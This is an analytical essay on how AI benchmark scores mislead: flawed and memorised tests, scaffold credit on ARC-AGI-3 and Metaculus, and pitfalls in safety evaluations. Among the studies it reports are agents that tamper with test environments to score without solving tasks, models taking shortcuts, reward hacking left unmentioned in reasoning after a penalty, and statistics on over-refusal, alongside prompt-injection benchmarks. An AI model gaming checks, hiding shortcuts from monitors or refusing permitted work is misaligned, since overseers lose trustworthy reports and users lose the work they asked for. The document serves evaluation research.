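Some tests had the opposite flaw and accepted wrong fixes. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers found such tests in 26 of the 500 problems.

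OpenAI also found that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of them. Memorization makes the flawed tests more harmful, because a model that can reproduce the original fix can use the function name the test requires and pass where a better programmer would fail.

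GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one, it recalled which software version had introduced an option that the test required but the problem description didn't clearly ask for. If memory explained all 31 solutions, it would account for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI has strong evidence that memory helped on some problems, but only weak evidence of how much it raised overall scores, because OpenAI doesn't estimate how many of the 31 solutions memory explains.

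OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less memorisation. But *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task, because agents could tamper with the test environment.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI still runs it, but blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history so that models can't look up the human fix during the test. These precautions don't help if a model already learned the fix in training.

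### Whether the ranking survives

These flaws don't matter much for comparing models if they help every model equally. Suppose two agents both pass the 38% of airline tasks that require no action, and one solves 60% of the remaining tasks while the other solves 40%. Their overall scores are 75% and 63%. The better agent is still ahead, although its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 12 and luck could more easily reverse it.

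The ranking can change if some agents exploit a flaw more than others. Suppose one agent solves 60% of tasks and never exploits the flaw, while another solves 50% and exploits it to pass half of the rest. The second agent scores 75% and ranks first.

Real agents do differ in this way. A null agent, which does nothing, ranked above the GPT-4o agent on the airline tasks, because the GPT-4o agent evidently failed some tasks that required no action. On BaitBench, Claude Opus 4.6 took shortcuts in 76.1% of its runs and Kimi K2.5 in 20.8%. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments, but the other six agents' rates ranged from 50.0% to 76.1%.

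Leakage can be just as uneven. In the ForecastGym experiment, the same model scored 0.194 with one company's filtered search and 0.080 with another's. Two developers using the same model with different search services could therefore have reported very different results.

Corrections have changed real rankings too. Zhu and colleagues report that better tests showed 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard to be wrong. The audit of Agents' Last Exam also changed the order of the five agents:

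| Agent | Recorded passes | Passes that survived the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 18 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 1 |

Claude Opus 5 stayed first, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell from joint second to fourth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fourth to joint second. The new order is also unreliable because there were so few passes, and Sediqin and colleagues caution against treating it as a ranking.

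Benchmark developers can check how much a known flaw matters by rescoring every agent without the affected tasks, provided they have kept the result of each task as well as the overall scores. They should also run a null agent before they publish the benchmark, which takes almost no effort and would have revealed the problem with τ-bench immediately.

An airline deciding whether an agent can handle refunds without supervision needs to know how often the agent will make mistakes with the airline's customers, and even a correct ranking doesn't measure that. Keren and colleagues created new customer-service tasks with a wider range of actions, less cooperative customers and misleading database entries. Gemini 3 Flash had succeeded on 82% to 94% of the τ²-bench tasks, depending on the type of business and the simulated customer, but it succeeded on only 28% to 61% of the new ones. The researchers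 made these tasks harder on purpose, so the drop doesn't prove that the original scores were undeserved. But an airline with difficult customers should expect results closer to the lower figures, even if Gemini 3 Flash ranks first on both sets of tasks.

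## Dividing credit between the model and its scaffold

Even a test without leaks or faulty grading usually measures a model and its scaffold together. A company that upgrades both at once may want to know how much of the improvement came from the new model. That question often has no single answer, because how much a better model helps depends on the scaffold around it.

Suppose researchers test a weak and a strong model, each with a bare prompt and with an elaborate scaffold, and record the percentage of tasks solved:

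| | Bare prompt | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 30 |
| Strong model | 40 | 70 |

The two improvements together add 50 points. If the company upgrades the model first, the score rises from 20 to 40, and the scaffold then adds 30. If it adds the scaffold first, the score rises from 20 to 30, and the strong model then adds 40. So the model's share of the 50 points is either 20 or 40, although the company ends up with the same system either way.

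The difference comes from 20 points that appear only when both improvements are present. For example, the scaffold might let the model run tests on its own code, and only the strong model might be able to fix the bugs they find.

### The Shapley division

One way to divide the credit is to average each improvement's contribution over the possible orders, a method named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. The model gets (20 + 40)/2, or 30 points, and the scaffold gets (30 + 10)/2, or 20. Equivalently, each improvement gets the points it adds to the weak model with a bare prompt, plus half of the 20 points that need both.

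Splitting those 20 points equally is a convention, and no experiment could show that it is right. The answer also depends on the starting point. Suppose the researchers start from no model instead of a weak one. The top row of the table is then 0 and 0, since a scaffold can't solve anything without a model. The model now gets (40 + 70)/2, or 55 points, and the scaffold gets (0 + 30)/2, or 15, down from 20, although the finished system is the same.

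Most practical decisions don't need the Shapley division. A company that already has the strong model and is deciding whether to pay for the scaffold only needs to compare 70 with 40. The division is more useful when people have to split a total, such as a payment to the two suppliers.

It also requires much more testing as parts are added, because researchers have to test every combination. Five parts make 32 versions and ten make 1,024. Developers therefore tend to remove one part at a time from the finished system, which can overstate or understate how much the parts contribute. In the example, going back to the weak model lowers the score by 40 points and removing the scaffold lowers it by 30, for a total of 70, although the whole improvement was only 50. If a bot uses two search services that find the same news, removing either one has no effect, but removing both could ruin the forecasts.

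### Metaculus's plain bots

Metaculus's in-house bots all use the same prompt, so their scores fill in one column of such a table. In spring 2026, when Metaculus scored these bots only against each other, the GPT-5.1 bot came first with 11.3 peer points per question (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5). The newer GPT-5.2, at the same reasoning setting, scored 8.6, and the older o3 scored 8.5. The intervals extend about four points on either side of each score, so the order of these three could easily be luck. The scores also measure each model's value with only one prompt, which has changed little since 2024 and may suit some models better than others.

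Metaculus compared the five best scaffolded bots in its fall 2025 tournament with their plain counterparts and found that the scaffolded bots led by 5 to 11 points per question. The best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus equated good scaffolding with about nine months of model progress. At that rate, the full range of leads corresponds to roughly six to twelve months.

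That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because Metaculus chose the five bots for their high scores. In spring, the average scores of most top bots had standard errors of about two points. If the errors in fall were similar and the five were the top scorers among 20 equally good bots, luck would have raised their scores by about 2.5 points on average. This could explain about half of a five-point lead, but only about a quarter of an eleven-point one.

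Prize winners in the fall tournament also made an average of about 28 model calls per question, compared with a plain bot's five forecasts, so some of their lead may come from averaging over more runs.

In spring 2026, for the first time, none of the in-house bots reached the top ten. One had won the tournament in early 2025, another came second the following season, and one was still tenth in the fall. Other developers have started choosing better models, so improved scaffolds may not be the only reason they overtook the in-house bots. By fall 2025, 34 of 39 bot makers who answered a survey were using one of the best available models, and Metaculus thinks that differences between scaffolds only began to show at that point.

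This is a general problem with using a ranking to judge how important a part is. If every entrant used the same model, the model would explain none of the differences between them, yet replacing it with a much weaker one would make them all perform worse.

#### From a survey to a cause

Metaculus also uses its surveys to look for what makes a scaffold good. In fall 2025, bots that used more research services tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. With only 39 responses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.65. Metaculus checked many other features, so some would have looked useful by chance.

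Even a precise correlation would not show that adding a search service improves a bot. Developers who pay for three services may also spend more time fixing bugs, and bugs can lose a bot many points in these tournaments. The developer of one strong open-source bot reported losing 80 points on one question because of a unit error, and about 150 from missing ten questions. Prize winners also have to answer the survey while other entrants can ignore it, so the losing bots in the sample may not be typical.

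Metaculus repeats the spring winner's description of the bot but does not attribute the win to anything in it. It also expects some of the advice bot makers give each other to be wrong, because few of them run controlled comparisons.

Metaculus used an automated procedure to improve the prompt for GPT-4.1. The new prompt produced forecasts closer to those of the Metaculus crowd than the old one did, but it scored worse on about 350 live questions, averaging 2.8 points against 4.7. A similar controlled comparison could test whether more research services help by running one bot with one, two and three services on the same questions.

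### One model, two setups

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark provides a more direct comparison, because its organisers run the same model in two different scaffolds. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the test as a set of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, in which players aren't told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

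ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. For OpenAI's models, it keeps hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

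OpenAI had argued for this change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers noticed that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

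The latest models also show large gaps. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. The other Claude score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page. It is well above the standard score, so it presumably reflects an adapted setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
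| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads by 11 points in the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 leads by about two points in the adapted one. The second lead means little because all three models are close to the maximum and ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

#### Dividing a misleading comparison

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, many people, including The Next Web in its launch coverage, compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July. The Next Web's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is another word for scaffold) points out that the 99.9% came from the adapted setup and the 7.8% from the standard one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup.

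The Shapley division roughly estimates how much each change contributed to the 92-point difference. It needs a score for GPT-5.6 Sol in the adapted setup, and the nearest available figure is the 38.3% that OpenAI measured on the public games.

| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The new model adds 55 points in the standard setup and 62 in the adapted one, an average of 58. The adapted setup adds about 30 points to the old model and 37 to the new one, an average of 34. Both changes mattered, but the model mattered more. The old model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better on the public games than on the hidden ones in the standard setup, so its 38% in the adapted setup may be too high. For every ten points it is too high, five points of credit should move from the setup to the model.

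By contrast, the upgrade from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 added 7.6 points in the standard setup but only 0.1 in the adapted one, because GPT-6 had already scored 99.9% there. When a scaffold brings the old model's score this close to the maximum, the test can't measure how much better the new model is.

#### Which setup measures the model

ARC Prize says that the standard setup compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted setup measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The organisers believe that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. OpenAI argues that the adapted setup is closer to how it trains its models and how customers use them. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but The Next Web confirms that any developer can use the same features.

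Testing models under identical conditions can still favor one of them. Gemini 4 Argon scores 48 points lower in the standard setup than in an adapted one, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores only about 17 points lower. That could be because Claude is better at writing useful notes, which is a real ability, or because Gemini's training made it depend more on reasoning that the standard setup discards. A customer whose software keeps the reasoning has little reason to care about the difference. But the adapted setups vary between developers, so comparing scores from them does not isolate the models either.

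The adapted setup also combines several features. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the adapted one. At that setting the model should have little hidden reasoning to keep, so compaction or another feature may explain much of the gain. Turning on each feature separately would show which ones raise the score.

### Comparisons at equal cost

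Extra spending can't explain the gain from the adapted setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% there at a computing cost of about $19,000, while at the same reasoning setting in the standard setup it scored 54.8% and cost $41,000. An elaborate scaffold usually costs more to run than a bare prompt, though. When it does, testers should give the plain model the same budget, for example by letting it try each task several times.

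Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* for a method in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites a scaffold after studying earlier attempts. Developers had reported that such rewriting improves results, but had not compared it with running the original scaffold more often. The researchers gave both approaches five rounds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and let both use the tasks' own tests to recognise a success. The table averages the results for three models.

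| Scaffold | One attempt | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.6% | 82.0% |
| Rewritten by an AI agent | 69.7% | 79.0% |

With one attempt each, the rewritten scaffold scored only two points higher than the original, a difference that could be chance with 89 tasks. A developer could still truthfully report that rewriting the scaffold raised the score from 67.6% to 79.0%, though the original scaffold gained more than that from five attempts alone.

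The three-point difference in the last column comes from the weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, so it doesn't show that rewriting is harmful either. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both approaches averaged about 86%.

When the agents could not see the tests, rewriting the scaffold scored 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2% for a single attempt with the original. Making five attempts and having the model choose the best one raised the score to 72.3%. Without reliable feedback, an agent evidently struggles to tell whether its changes improve a scaffold.

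Rewriting the scaffold helped much more on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent that adapted it to each game scored 80% higher than one that spent the same budget revising its attempts with a fixed scaffold. Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit the method because they are unfamiliar, leave plenty of room for improvement and give frequent feedback.

Equal budgets are especially important on ARC-AGI-3 because its score counts only moves in the game, not reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the system. A system with a code interpreter can therefore build a copy of the game, try thousands of plans in it and play only the best one. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra, running in a more advanced scaffold, write its own maze solvers and planning programs, and noted that the human players had no such tools.

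A spending limit would make comparisons between systems fairer. ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra results it published cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. The foundation's public competition has stricter limits, requiring every entry to run offline on the same hardware within a fixed time.

In one competition entry, the scaffold helped make up for a cheaper model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open Qwen model, one graphics card and nine hours. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, although the two results may come from different games. Frieder credits a combination of choices, including compressing the model to fit the hardware and having the agents record confirmed rules in files. One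 selected entry also used weights with further training, so the scaffold does not deserve all the credit.

### Scaffolds built for a particular test

A scaffold can also raise a score by containing knowledge of the test. The Decoder reports that in testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built scaffold scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game but 0% on an unfamiliar one with the same scaffold. The developers' knowledge of the familiar game evidently accounts for most of the 97.1%.

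ARC Prize excludes such scaffolds from its main leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the scaffold. According to the company blog Noqta, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, objects to scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is such a setting, since it would help with almost any long task.

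Many scaffolds fall in between. Zeng, Wang and colleagues present one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official setup and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

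Schema's method could work on games its developers have never seen, and perhaps on other problems with hidden rules. But it was tested on public games, so the developers could have adjusted the scaffold to suit them. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which adds a selection effect. Only a test on hidden games would show how much of the 95.4% carries over.

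ARC Prize describes a prize-winning competition entry whose best run had all of its extra machinery turned off. The entry's developer had found that scores on the public games poorly predicted scores on the leaderboard.

The vendor Strands Agents makes a stronger claim for general-purpose scaffolding. It says its open-source toolkit for building agents was not designed for this benchmark, yet raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If the developers changed nothing for the test, the same toolkit should improve other models and help with other long tasks. Anyone can check this because the code is public.

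Testers can measure how specific a scaffold is to a benchmark by moving it in stages, first to new tasks from the same benchmark, then to a different benchmark. A step that looks up how often similar events have happened should help a forecasting bot on any forecasting site. Code that converts the bot's answers into Metaculus's format for numeric questions helps only on Metaculus. A shipping company choosing a bot to forecast port strikes should give credit for the lookup step and ignore the formatting code.

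Credit also depends on who supplied the knowledge, and when. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, GPT-6 Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting where the patrols would go. The programs were useful only for that game, but the system worked out the rules while playing, so it deserves credit for them. If a developer saved those programs and supplied them at the start of the next run, the score might be higher, but it would no longer be evidence that the system can learn an unfamiliar game.

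## Credit in claims about danger and safety

Suppose a developer tests whether its agent can break into a practice copy of a bank's network. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success, so fifty independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. The 64% figure would overstate the agent's hacking skill in a comparison, but it is the right figure for the bank, because a criminal can also run the agent fifty times. Success through repeated tries, averaging or a scaffold counts in full when assessing whether a system can cause harm, because anyone who misuses the system can use the same methods.

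A claim that an AI agent is safe needs evidence that the agent was able to do the harmful thing. Suppose a developer's agent never breaks into a network, and the developer concludes that it refuses to commit crimes. If the agent can't operate the network tools, it would have failed even if it had been willing to break in.

How much an agent's clumsiness weakens the evidence from a safety test depends on how often a badly behaved agent would pass the test. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of being well behaved before the test, and a well-behaved agent passes 95% of the time. If a badly behaved agent passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the agent is well behaved to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or 90%. If a badly behaved agent is so clumsy that it passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. In that case, the pass gives almost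 no reason to think that the agent is well behaved, though the clumsiness doesn't show that it is dangerous.

Finding one way to cause harm is enough to show that harm is possible. But a claim that a system behaves well also covers situations nobody has tested, so it depends on why the tests came out well.

### Limits on counting danger in full

A success rate over fifty tries is relevant only if a real attacker would get fifty tries. If the bank locks an attacker out after three failures, the chance of a break-in is about 6%. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy for a break-in but hard for advice that takes months to test in a laboratory.

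Success that depends on a flaw in the test does not count at all as evidence of danger, because the flaw would not help anyone break into a real system, such as a bank's. An agent may have been credited with breaking into a practice network because the grading program accepted an empty report, or because the network's password was in the agent's training data.

A substitute baseline is also useful here, but the substitute is a person without the system. If a criminal could do as much with a search engine and free hacking tools, the agent adds little danger, even if it is dangerous. This comparison doesn't depend on how much of the agent's success came from its base model.

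### A laboratory trial with novices

The worry that AI could help people make biological weapons comes partly from written tests. The best models outperform experts on some benchmarks of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. But *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a way to test for dangerous capabilities, notes that the standard tests of hazardous knowledge measure a model's knowledge in single-turn exchanges. A person who wants to do harm has to apply that knowledge over weeks of physical work.

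In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with five laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions, unlimited attempts and no human guidance. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. The unlimited attempts and missing classifiers suit a question about danger, since a determined person would keep trying and would look for a way around the safeguards.

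Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants struggled to get accurate help from the models, which often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. So a high score on a written test shows that a model has relevant knowledge, but a novice may be unable to use that knowledge.

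The trial is much weaker as evidence that the models were safe. Only nine people finished the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

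Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 monitored steps. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues devised another analysis, from which they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

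The models are also old. The trial began in June 2025 with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. GPT-5 arrived more than halfway through, and OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate and note that better interfaces or laboratory automation could change it. A newer model's high score on a written test doesn't prove that a novice could use it to do harm, but a trial of mid-2025 models can't rule that out.

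### Safe because unable

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on any test that only counts harmful actions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that testers using that standard may judge GPT-5 to be less safe than GPT-2, a 2019 model too weak to help design a weapon.

Real safety tests have this problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from several agent-safety benchmarks run on the same models. One of them, AgentHarm, asks agents to carry out harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete. It records refusals separately, and they don't affect this score. Another, InjecAgent, measures how well agents resist malicious instructions planted in the material they read. GPQA is a difficult science test with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%.

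| Model | AgentHarm safety (1 is safest) | Resistance to planted instructions (1 is best) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 30.4% |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 66.3% |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 44.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models, had the best AgentHarm score. It may have refused many of the tasks or failed at them, and the score doesn't distinguish refusal from failure. Inability doesn't explain the whole ranking, though, since Mistral-Large is also fairly weak at science and had the worst score.

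The WASP benchmark tests whether web agents resist planted instructions. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, and WASP's creators described the agents' protection as largely "security by incompetence". In one version of the test, the agent sees the malicious instruction only after clicking a link. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) observes that an agent may therefore "resist" only because following the instruction is too much work. Its revised test includes an attack that needs just one click.

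Testers can also report inability as a separate outcome. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) does this for agents that operate phones. On a hard set of 102 cases, the Gemini, Claude and Seed agents did nothing useful 37% to 44% of the time. When they took a relevant action, it was safe 82% to 89% of the time. An agent in the middle of both ranges would do nothing useful in 40% of cases and act safely in 85% of the rest. It would do harm in 9% of all cases, so it would score 91% for safety on a test that counts only harm, even though it acted safely in only 51%.

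Sometimes an agent's environment prevents the harm its actions would have caused. If an agent tries to send money to a fraudster but the account is empty, the transfer fails. *AgentAbstain* (2026) argues that testers can't credit the model's reasoning for this result, and should distinguish it from a case in which the agent recognised the danger and declined.

An agent's inability to do harm can still support a narrower safety claim. A developer whose agent fails at break-ins, even with a good scaffold and many tries, can fairly say that it poses little danger of that kind today. The claim should be dated, because the next model or a better scaffold may succeed. A filter that blocks harmful requests can also make a product safer without changing the model, but only where users have to go through it.

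### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request also does no harm. On R-Judge, another of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

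Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models tested, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. It also comes within 0.012 of the F1 of o3-mini, which correctly labeled 97% of the safe records as safe. A better measure is the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe ones, which is 0.5 for the program.

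Real models also show this kind of caution. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that models that do well on tests of refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on tests of answering harmless requests that look suspicious. Developers should therefore report results from both kinds of test.

A few agent benchmarks now separate refusal from other outcomes. *SafeArena* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of directly worded harmful web tasks, which helps explain why it completed fewer of them than other models did. The coding benchmark *SABER*, unrelated to the τ-bench paper of the same name, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there is a clear safe way to finish the task. It classifies 12.5% of results as "Incapable", meaning the agent avoided harm by abandoning the task or refusing needlessly.

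Frequent refusal may not protect against the worst cases. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the reflex that makes an agent block harmless actions can also make it miss a dangerous one that lacks the usual warning signs.

### General ability and "safetywashing"

In 2024, a group led by the Center for AI Safety asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the title word for presenting gains in ability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

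1. Test many models on twelve ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted sum of those scores that varies most between models (the first principal component). This is each model's capabilities score. Among 26 chat models, it captured about 71% of the variation in ability scores.
3. Rank the models by this score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the two rankings agree.

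The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. Suppose the five ablest models, in order, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed ones −100%.

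| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

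The ability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety tests correlate with ability about as strongly as another ability test would. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. That threshold is rough, because with 26 models a measured correlation of 40% could reflect a true one anywhere from about zero to 70%.

When the researchers compared models on a multiple-choice test, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so they mostly reflected how much each model knew. A more direct measure of how well confidence matched accuracy had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

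A high correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't prove that capability raised the safety scores, because the developers of the most capable models may also do the best safety work. If capability did raise a model's truthfulness score, users still get fewer false answers, but the developer can't credit its safety work for the improvement without comparing the model with others of similar capability. Suppose a new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test, up from 70 for its predecessor, and other developers' equally capable models average 79. Only one of the ten points can then be credited to anything the developer did differently.

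#### Findings since 2024

Desai and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to ability than to scores on other tests with the same label. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more able models tended to do worse. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

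The researchers also found that BBQ, a bias test, seems to measure reasoning. It can be scored for accuracy as well as for bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

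Correlations based on a few models can mislead. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models. When they tested 18 models, the trade-off disappeared (correlation +0.02).

They also found that more capable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. On a test like this, adjusting scores for capability can help a developer, because a very capable model with only an average score has done better than expected for its capability.

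### The safest of many versions

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and their safety scores vary. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models further on five harmless datasets, using four settings for each combination. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 400. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and less common later. A researcher could therefore make such training look dangerous by reporting an early checkpoint, or harmless by reporting a late one.

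Chance can also make the selected checkpoint look safer than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints would each give harmful answers to 5% of prompts in the long run, and a developer tests each on 400 prompts. If their errors are independent, the best will typically appear to give harmful answers to only about 3.3%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by how well the model does its intended task, which prevents developers from picking the checkpoint with the luckiest safety score. For a claim about danger, testers should instead report the most harmful version that anyone could obtain.

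In the same experiments, some models also looked dangerous because they could not answer properly. After training on multiple-choice questions, they began answering safety questions with single letters. Llama Guard, an AI model that judges whether answers are harmful, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

### When the measure changes and the behaviour does not

AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour, such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it takes a shortcut that satisfies the grading program without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for these shortcuts also affected the written reasoning.

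*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a report in which words related to hacking appeared 61% less often in a model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the words in its reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

These percentages have different bases, so counts are easier to compare. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that number rose by 26%, as the signs of shortcuts in its solutions did.

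| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut.

In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it doesn't explain why the shortcuts became more common. Google deserves credit for publishing a result that makes one of its possible safety measures look unreliable.

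Checking the solutions as well as the reasoning exposed the problem here, but it doesn't show which part of training changes a behaviour. Researchers are starting to measure that directly. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for finding which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

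### The complaint that developers can't win

A developer could object that this standard makes it look bad whether its agent completes a dangerous task or fails. Critics count a success in full, however many tries it took, but say an agent that fails was merely incompetent.

An agent's inability to do a harmful task is evidence that it poses less danger. A developer that has tried hard to make its agent succeed, and failed, can report that result with confidence, but it can't also claim that the agent chose to behave well.

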